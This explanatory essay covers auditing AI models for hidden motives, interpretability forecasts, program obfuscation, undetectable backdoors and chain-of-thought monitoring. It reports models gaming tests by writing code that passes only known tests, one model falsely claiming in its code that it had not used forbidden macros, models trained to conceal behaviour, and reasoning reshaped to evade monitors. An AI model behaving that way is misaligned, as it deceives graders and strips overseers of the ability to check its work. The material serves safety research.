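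One model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of it, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With each of two of the black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools that used activations helped to find that. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work there, and the investigator then tested how it treated such users.

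An investigator can also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder surfaced features for competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what an investigator does with it may narrow.

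These success rates are too low to solve Alice's problem. Suppose an audit never flags an honest AI and finds a hidden instruction to steal 58% of the time. Bobble then averages 42% of $150,000, or $63,000, by sending a thief, compared with $25,000 by sending an honest AI. The audit would have to catch at least five in six thieves to remove Bobble's incentive to send one. If Alice initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is a thief, a clean audit lowers her estimate only to about 30%.

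Even that is generous, because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. On the other hand, Alice would know she was looking for theft, while the investigator had to consider every possible kind of misbehaviour.

Activations mattered more in an earlier auditing game. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with the reward model, the system that rates responses during training. It had been trained on invented research describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to exploit most of them without admitting it. Three of four human teams found the motive. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*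 (2025) reports that AI investigators working alone found it 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both essential to finding the motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a different AI investigator natural language autoencoders in a version of the same game. The investigator could find the motive without any access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoders' descriptions and found this described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text revealed features for individual biases but not the motive that connected them. But when the investigator could search the part of the training data that contained the invented research, that search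 worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, whereas a goal that developed throughout training might leave more diffuse traces.

### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Suppose an AI agent takes the place of Parfit's hitchhiker and promises a driver a reward for a ride out of the desert. If it gets home and doesn't pay, an investigator may want to explain why. When it makes the promise, the driver may want to detect whether it intends to pay. But the driver's decision depends on a forecast of whether it will pay once it gets home.

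Current tools are best at explaining what a model has already done, partly because the investigator knows which act to explain and can look for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as though the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

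Tools that describe a model's activations can sometimes detect an intention that the model doesn't express. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output never discussed deceiving anyone, but according to the descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

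Accurately reading a model's current state isn't enough to predict what it will do later. The agent in the desert may sincerely intend to pay, then change its mind when it sees its bank balance. Its activations in the desert don't include its response to the balance, because the balance isn't yet part of its input. The driver could show a copy of the agent an imitation of the front door and read the activations there, but that test would have all the problems of a sandbox. Otherwise, the driver would have to find internal signs of a general rule, such as "keep promises even when you no longer benefit", and know that the agent will still follow it in the new situation.

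### Forecasts for unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this kind of forecast on 270 small networks that learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correct. Two rules gave the same answer on every training example. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The string "))((" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule, and the training data contained no strings like it.

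The researchers looked inside the networks while they processed familiar strings. Some networks had attention heads that distinguished positions where a closing bracket had come too early from other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could forecast behaviour on inputs the networks had not yet seen. A similar pattern helped predict how 79 language models would turn unfamiliar English sentences into questions.

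The most common type of these heads was a reliable sign that a network followed the nesting rule, even though the heads worked against it. When Li and colleagues made all the attention in a network uniform, networks with the common type followed the rule more often, while networks with the less common type followed it less often, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule.

Disabling attention also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it had a large effect on the new strings. Testing an explanation on familiar inputs can therefore miss mechanisms that matter on other inputs. Some networks classified the new strings only by their first bracket, a third rule that they didn't use on familiar strings.

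Li and colleagues could find the heads that indicated which rule a network followed because they had hundreds of comparable networks and knew which rules to expect. A supplier has only one purchasing agent to study and can't assume that it follows one of two known rules about when to keep a secret.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct. One task was to decide whether an item's price lies within a given range. Earlier research had identified which activations carry the result of this comparison. The researchers copied these activations from a new case into the model's processing of cases that it answers correctly. If the answers change as the comparison implies, the model is probably using its normal method, and its answer to the new case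 is probably right.

They compared this with a probe and with the model's own confidence, first in the usual format and then with a different currency format, such as lira signs instead of dollar signs. Each score is the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Usual format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
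| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Copying the known activations | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods until the format changed. Copying the known activations gave the best result in eight of ten format changes across five tasks. Its advantage was smaller on a test of mixed school and university subjects, where nobody knows much about how the model finds its answers.

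This supports the idea that explanations of how a model works help to predict its behavior, but it covers only part of what Alice needs. The method requires the model to process the new case, so it predicts whether an answer will be right, not what the model would do in a situation it hasn't been shown. It also requires researchers to know how the model does the task, and they have worked out how a model compares two prices but not how it decides whether to steal.

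In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied similar tools to an agent on live websites. At each step, the agent had to pick an action from a list, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose one that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict such errors before the agent wrote its first token. It scored 0.80 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. Steering with a probe at a slightly later point corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At the overall error rate, that would reduce invented actions from about 33% of steps to about 10%.

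But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in a data format called JSON, the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. They also failed to trace the errors to particular parts of the network, and their best adjustment of selected components fixed only 8.9% of the errors. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history even when the researchers scrambled the list. So an explanation based on the list would be right for some steps and wrong for others that looked the same from outside.

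A score of 0.80 would correspond to an accuracy of only about 72% if the probe's outputs for honest and dishonest agents followed bell curves of equal width. The driver in Parfit's desert needs only 53%, so he could use such a probe if it worked on promises. Alice needs almost 86%, which would take a score of about 0.93. Her negotiation may also differ from the probe's training examples by more than the format of a list.

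### How far can reading go?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if people could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. At present they can discover jailbreaks only by trying them. He also thinks better interpretability would let people use models for high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can yet set firm limits on a model's behaviour.

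Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will ever deliver high reliability for superintelligent systems. He still wants to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". He explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) that his team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how models work and now judged its methods by their performance on concrete tasks. One reason was that simple steering had worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness.

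Most 2026 publications fall between these positions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Lee and colleagues believe interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, hold up in replication, and predict new behaviour. The best argument for optimism is how fast the methods are improving. Activation oracles got better as researchers increased the amount and variety of training data, and natural language autoencoders found a planted motive that sparse autoencoders had missed.

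Much of the disagreement is about how much to trust a tool when it finds nothing wrong. Even an unreliable tool can be very useful for finding hidden motives, because investigators can check what it finds in other ways, as the Anthropic researchers did with the Russian replies. To interpret a search that finds nothing, they have to know how often the tool misses something. Amodei's hope of blocking every jailbreak requires a tool that misses almost none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their method would detect information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

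Nanda's layers could in principle add up to something reliable if their misses were independent. If Alice had three independent checks that each missed 42% of thieves, only about 7% would get past all three, well below the one in six she can tolerate. But in AuditBench, training a model to hide its behaviour in conversation also made nearly every other check less useful. Among the models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

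## Can a system be made unreadable, or kept readable?

The AuditBench models were trained to hide their behaviour, but the training didn't guarantee that it would stay hidden, and some tools still found it. Cryptographers want to conceal how a program works even from someone who has a complete copy, and to prove that the concealment can't be undone. Obfuscation, as they call it, changes a program so that it works the same but is harder to understand by inspection.

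### Hiding everything except the answers

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) set out the theory of program obfuscation in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001. They reprint a prize-winning entry from a contest for unreadable code, a Morse code translator that looks like random punctuation, and joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". A trained neural network is already in that state without anyone trying to obfuscate it.

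Contest entries only confuse people, and a patient reader can work them out. Barak and colleagues asked for a "virtual black box", a program for which white-box access gives no advantage over black-box access. If someone can efficiently work something out from the obfuscated program, they must also be able to work it out by sending the program inputs and reading the outputs.

Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than running it would. Their proof uses two long secret numbers, a and b. Program C returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost never guess a, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns 0. But someone who has C's code can feed it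 to D, which returns 1. This works even if the code is scrambled, because D only needs to run it. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, and also construct programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any working version.

These programs are contrived, and the theorem rules out only a method that protects every program. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one an obfuscated version came from.

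This would be easy with unlimited computing time. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that the obfuscator could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing. Equivalent programs of the same size would then become identical, with no trace of how the programmer wrote them.

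The weaker guarantee doesn't promise to hide anything in particular, but *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts a proof that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is also the best possible one. Suppose another version of a program, of similar size, hides a secret well. Nobody can tell an obfuscation of the original from an obfuscation of that version, so the obfuscated original can't reveal more than that version does.

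For years, every efficient construction relied on mathematical assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai gave the first construction from long-studied assumptions, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. One of the four assumptions is that it is hard to recover a secret from many linear equations if each contains a small error. Another would fail against a large quantum computer.

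This is still far from hiding a language model. The 2026 plan for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make indistinguishability obfuscation practical, is to obfuscate programs with inputs of 64 bits or more. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of text, while a purchasing agent's prompt may contain many thousands.

### Obfuscated programs still run

Suppose the factory owner's purchasing agent is a short program that accepts any price up to $70, and the owner obfuscates it perfectly. A supplier with a copy can't find the limit in the code, but can find it by offering the copy different prices. The copy accepts $50 and refuses $75, so the limit is between them, and the supplier can keep halving the range. If the limit is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 100, seven offers are enough.

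A secret is safe in an obfuscated program only if nobody can learn it by running the program. A 64-bit password would be safe, because trying every possibility at a million a second would take almost 600,000 years. Most of what other parties want to know about an agent is more like the price limit, because it concerns what the agent will do in a situation they can describe. They can find this out by running a copy, however scrambled the code, so obfuscation blocks inspection far more than simulation.

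Obfuscation could even make simulation more common. Barak and colleagues give software protection as its most direct application, because a seller could hand over a working program without revealing the method inside. If Bobble could do this with its AI, it would have less reason to keep the code from Alice, and her $7,000 test would still work.

The test would still miss a backdoor with a trigger as hard to guess as a password, and if the code were obfuscated, reading it wouldn't help either.

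### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection or ordinary test will find. A defender may still be able to make such behaviour harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

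Their simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers, wrapping round to 0 after some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose 17 + 25 is one of them. The program gives the same wrong answer every time, so the user instead picks a random number u and has the program calculate 17 + u, then 25 − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and the user never learns which inputs were bad.

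The trick needs a task with known structure, so that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks whose true answers lie close to a linear formula or a polynomial, and to some others, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious. But no formula connects the situations in which an agent should keep a supplier's costs secret, so it is hard to see how this would work for promises. Also, only whoever runs the model can use the defence, so a supplier can't apply it to someone else's agent.

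*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to decide, as each input arrives, whether it triggers hidden behaviour. In the paper's game, an attacker picks a function, a trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who also chose the trigger could make the two cases indistinguishable.

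The defender predicts the function's answer on the suspicious input from its answers on a random sample of inputs. If the prediction differs from the actual answer, something is probably wrong. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote. Given unlimited computing time, this defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every pattern of yes and no. For a network with billions of weights, d is probably in the billions too.

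With realistic computing time, the defence works for any kind of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples, but it fails for general programs. Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker can combine obfuscation with a cryptographic source of pseudorandom numbers to hide the alteration from any efficient defender.

Defenders have a better chance against hidden behaviour that gets into a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model learned the hidden rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by rerunning the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were easy to plant were also easy to reconstruct, while poisoning failed to plant a rule that was too hard to reconstruct.

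But defenders seldom have those examples, because they don't know which inputs are triggers. The result also doesn't limit what a developer can do by altering the weights directly. If Bobble is honest and worries about what outsiders have slipped into its training data, the result is more reassuring to Bobble than to Alice.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is the most readable source of information about a model's reasoning today, because it is mostly in ordinary language. After AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running.

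*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for a model's written reasoning to be useful for monitoring. The model has to need the reasoning for hard tasks, people have to be able to read it, and it has to match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor, usually another AI model, has to catch harmful behaviour by reading the reasoning, and it has to do better with the reasoning than by watching the model's actions alone.

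Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, tested six kinds of hint. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of the cases in which they used it. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

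The influence may be detectable earlier in the activations. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted the model's use of a hint as well as an AI monitor did after reading the whole text.

Someone with a copy of the model can run it repeatedly, which improves the odds of catching a plan that only sometimes appears in its output. If an agent's plan to leak a supplier's costs appears in 20% of runs, independently each time, someone who reads ten runs has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. But a 20% rate could also be an average over some influences that appear in every run and others that never appear, and extra runs don't help reveal the ones that never appear.

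Hint tests may understate how faithful written reasoning is, because a model that has been given the answer doesn't need to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise finds that the role of reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. This would help predictors, who mostly care about complicated schemes. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures even when the model couldn't do without the reasoning, though only for harmless behaviours and in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

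A reader can also predict an agent's actions from written reasoning that is somewhat unfaithful. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that it will accept $90 because the part is well made, when the supplier's flattery actually swayed it. A reader who believes the explanation will still predict the action correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers have to measure the two properties separately, because the links from computation to text and from text to monitor can each fail.

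Reading the text does seem to help. In tests on two small models, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than those that read the reasoning. Davies and Bearman also cite an evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but the tasks and scores differ too much to rank the companies.

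Like reading activations, reading a model's written reasoning mostly helps predict what it will do soon. The model writes its reasoning once it is in the situation, so a monitor at the purchasing company can stop a payment that the agent is about to make. But Parfit's driver still couldn't read in advance what an AI hitchhiker will think when it reaches its front door.

### Reasoning became harder to monitor in 2026

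OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that OpenAI's tests measure how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour appears in its reasoning.

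Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It is also far better at shaping its reasoning on request. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on this, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a test in which just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

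Davies and Bearman collected what the three leading developers have disclosed:

| Model | Ease of monitoring | Ability to control its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially lower than before | Substantially higher than in two earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic has raised similar concerns | Slightly higher than in Mythos Preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Lower than before, but the reasoning is still legible and informative | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, for reasoning of equal length |

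A model that can reshape its reasoning won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade the monitor. The company saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

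One possible cause is the network's design. Press reports suggest that Astra passes its activations through the same layers several times, which would let it do more of its thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman. They note that no developer has confirmed using a design that bypasses written language entirely. But such a design could make models faster and more capable, so competition pushes developers toward it.

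Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning contains something objectionable, the model may learn to leave that out of the text and go on acting as before. This can happen by accident, for instance if the reasoning leaks into what a grading program sees. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that reasoning can become less informative when the reward is badly specified, even if nobody is training against a monitor.

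OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, yet it released Astra with the lower scores. Each company may hesitate to make sacrifices for readable reasoning without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. Davies and Bearman hope that routine disclosure would provide it. In their audit, no developer had reported all five indicators, one for each condition, though each indicator had been reported by at least one developer.

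They also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning. Google DeepMind has said it may allow this when an assurance task requires it, and METR has read unedited reasoning from several companies. Developers have reasons to keep it from everyone else, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A supplier negotiating with an AI purchasing agent will normally see neither the reasoning nor the monitor's verdict.

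### When silence counts as bad news

An agent that would gain if others could see it lacked an option wants to be readable, at least on that point. Parfit's hitchhiker would have benefited greatly from a face that showed his promise was sincere. An old argument in economics holds that such agents, and nearly all others, will voluntarily disclose what they are like. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

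Suppose that every purchasing agent has an honesty score, that all scores from 0 to 100 are equally common, and that each owner can prove its agent's score for free. Suppliers give each agent a discount in dollars equal to the score they expect it to have. If nobody disclosed, suppliers would assume the average score and give $50. Owners of agents that score above 50 would then gain by proving it. The remaining silent agents would average 25, so owners of agents that score above 25 would disclose too, bringing the silent average down to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when suppliers assume that a silent agent has a score of 0.

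If proof costs money, unravelling stops before everyone discloses. Suppose proof costs c, and an owner with score t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. That owner gets t − c by disclosing and t/2, the average score of everyone below t, by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so if proof costs $10, owners with scores below 20 stay silent. At $50 or more, nobody discloses.

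It also stops early if some owners have no proof to give. Suppose a share q of them, spread evenly over the scores, can't show suppliers anything credible. An owner can now hide a bad score among them. The score below which owners prefer to stay silent works out as

t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

If 10% of owners lack proof, owners with scores below about 24 stay silent. If 90% lack it, the cutoff rises to about 49, and silence is hardly bad news. The share without proof is presumably high for AI agents, since few owners can prove to a stranger which model, prompt and tools their agent uses.

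Unravelling may help explain why OpenAI published Astra's poor results. By then, the company was reporting monitorability with its major releases, so leaving the figures out would have invited people to assume the worst. This pressure is weak for measures that most developers don't report, because omitting them looks normal.

### Proof that gives away too much

Someone may decline to use even free and perfect proof if it would also expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about war in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 2 has an army that is either strong or weak, and a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Country 1 knows neither the army's strength nor the spot's location. It proposes a division of the territory, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight.

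Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A strong Country 2 then expects 60 from war, and a weak one expects 20. If Country 1 offers 60, it always gets peace and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 80, but a strong one fights and Country 1 can expect only 20. The low offer is better for Country 1 whenever it believes Country 2 is more than one-third likely to be weak. If Country 2 is in fact strong, it refuses that offer, and the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

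A strong Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also see the vulnerable spot. Country 1 wouldn't risk a surprise attack if it had to guess between two places, because it would lose more from a miss than it would gain from a hit. If it knew the place, it would attack. Proving its strength would only get Country 2 an offer of 60, which is no better than war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

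The factory owner is in a similar position. The records that show how its purchasing agent will behave may also show what the part is worth to the owner. Being able to prove that value can itself hurt the owner. Suppose 60% of owners value the part at $80 and the rest at $100, and the supplier makes it for $60. If nobody can prove their value, the supplier does best to charge just under $80, earning about $20 per sale, and owners who value the part at $100 pay about $20 less than it is worth to them. If owners can prove their values, those who value it at $80 may do so to avoid a higher price. The supplier then knows that any owner who offers no proof values the part at $100, and charges almost that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows more generally that, in some equilibria, someone who can disclose evidence may be worse off than if disclosure were impossible.

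DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that can examine the other's program before it reveals anything. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if Country 1's program will respond with an agreed division and no attack. A strong Country 2 could then get 65 and Country 1 35, which is better for both than war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, the parties can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided it gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it.

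The simplest version works like CliqueBot and cooperates only with one exact set of programs, so even a harmless difference in the code prevents cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that simulates the other side's program to see whether it discloses and cooperates. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes them do it at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but with ε at 1% it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

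If a program contains its owner's secrets, the other side also learns them by reading the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or letting copies of both agents read each other inside a sealed box. The copies could report only what their programs had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if either tried to send out anything more. Each side would still need proof that the code in the box controls the real agent.

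DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor AI systems meet these requirements. The programs in their proofs are short and specify explicitly what they will disclose and when. A neural network's commitments, if it has any, are encoded somewhere in its weights, and agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it.

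## Can behaviour be predicted without running the system?

A supplier who tests a copy of a purchasing agent has to imitate the negotiation, and the agent may detect the imitation. Deducing the agent's behaviour from its code and weights, by mathematical proof, would avoid both problems. Parfit's driver could then verify, before setting off, that an AI hitchhiker would pay after getting home, regardless of what it found there. Results in theoretical computer science limit this kind of deduction, but the limits are narrower than they sound.

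### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit is Rice's theorem, from 1953. As *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) states it, no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs show it and others don't.

The proof is short. Suppose someone invents a checker that takes any program and always says correctly whether it will ever print a supplier's confidential costs. Now take some other program P, which has nothing to do with the costs, and write a program Q with two steps:

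1. Run P until it finishes, without printing anything.
2. Print the costs.

Q prints the costs if P finishes, but never reaches that second step if P runs forever. So the checker's answer about Q would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing had already shown that no program can determine this for every P. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The second program would run forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

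Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it allows methods that sometimes answer "don't know" and proofs about one particular program. Programmers also avoid the problem by checking a stricter condition than the one they care about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, needed to know whether a program's output depends on a private list of random numbers, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. They instead check whether the program reads the list. This check wrongly rejects programs that read the numbers but ignore them, but it never passes a program whose output depends on them.

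Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't cover a language model with fixed weights. The proof needs programs that might run forever, but a network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and the software around it limits the length of the input and the answer. The model therefore always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, a table of the output probabilities for each input would settle every question about its behaviour.

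An agent that can write and run its own programs and keep unlimited notes is closer to the system the theorem describes, because it might run P. But real agents have finite memory, and their operators can stop them after an hour.

### More inputs than anyone can check

Nobody could fill in the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are exactly 1,000 tokens long (a page or two of text) is

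100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token inputs. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. In the same time, a computer a billion times faster could check every six-token input, but not every seven-token input.

Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each of the 1,000 positions, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ sensible inputs.

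A proof can cover every possible input at once. For example, it can show that a short purchasing program with a $70 limit refuses every higher price, including prices nobody has tried. But such reasoning needs readable code, which a trained network lacks.

### Proofs about ordinary code

For ordinary software, this kind of proof, called formal verification, used to take experts years but has recently become much easier to get. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

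Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

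The project also found bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so running the decoder on ordinary pictures would never have revealed it.

The proofs cover single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a mathematical model of Linux. They guarantee only the properties that somebody wrote down. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that before an AI can verify an application, someone has to specify formally how it should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

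A separate experiment by Anthropic shows how much depends on knowing the rule that software is meant to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known bugs in which software broke such a rule. Claude Mythos 5 had the source code and had to produce an input that triggered each bug.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
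|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, informally | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 bugs by reviewing the code without the rule. The models may have memorised some of the older bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognised by name. Here, reading the code revealed far more about its behaviour than running it on many inputs did.

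The rule "never crashes" is easy to state, but "never reveals the supplier's costs" is much harder because someone would have to define which sentences reveal them. For example, it is unclear whether a purchasing agent breaks the rule if it tells a rival, "I think others could go below $65". Even with a good definition, it might not be possible to prove that the system follows the rule. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

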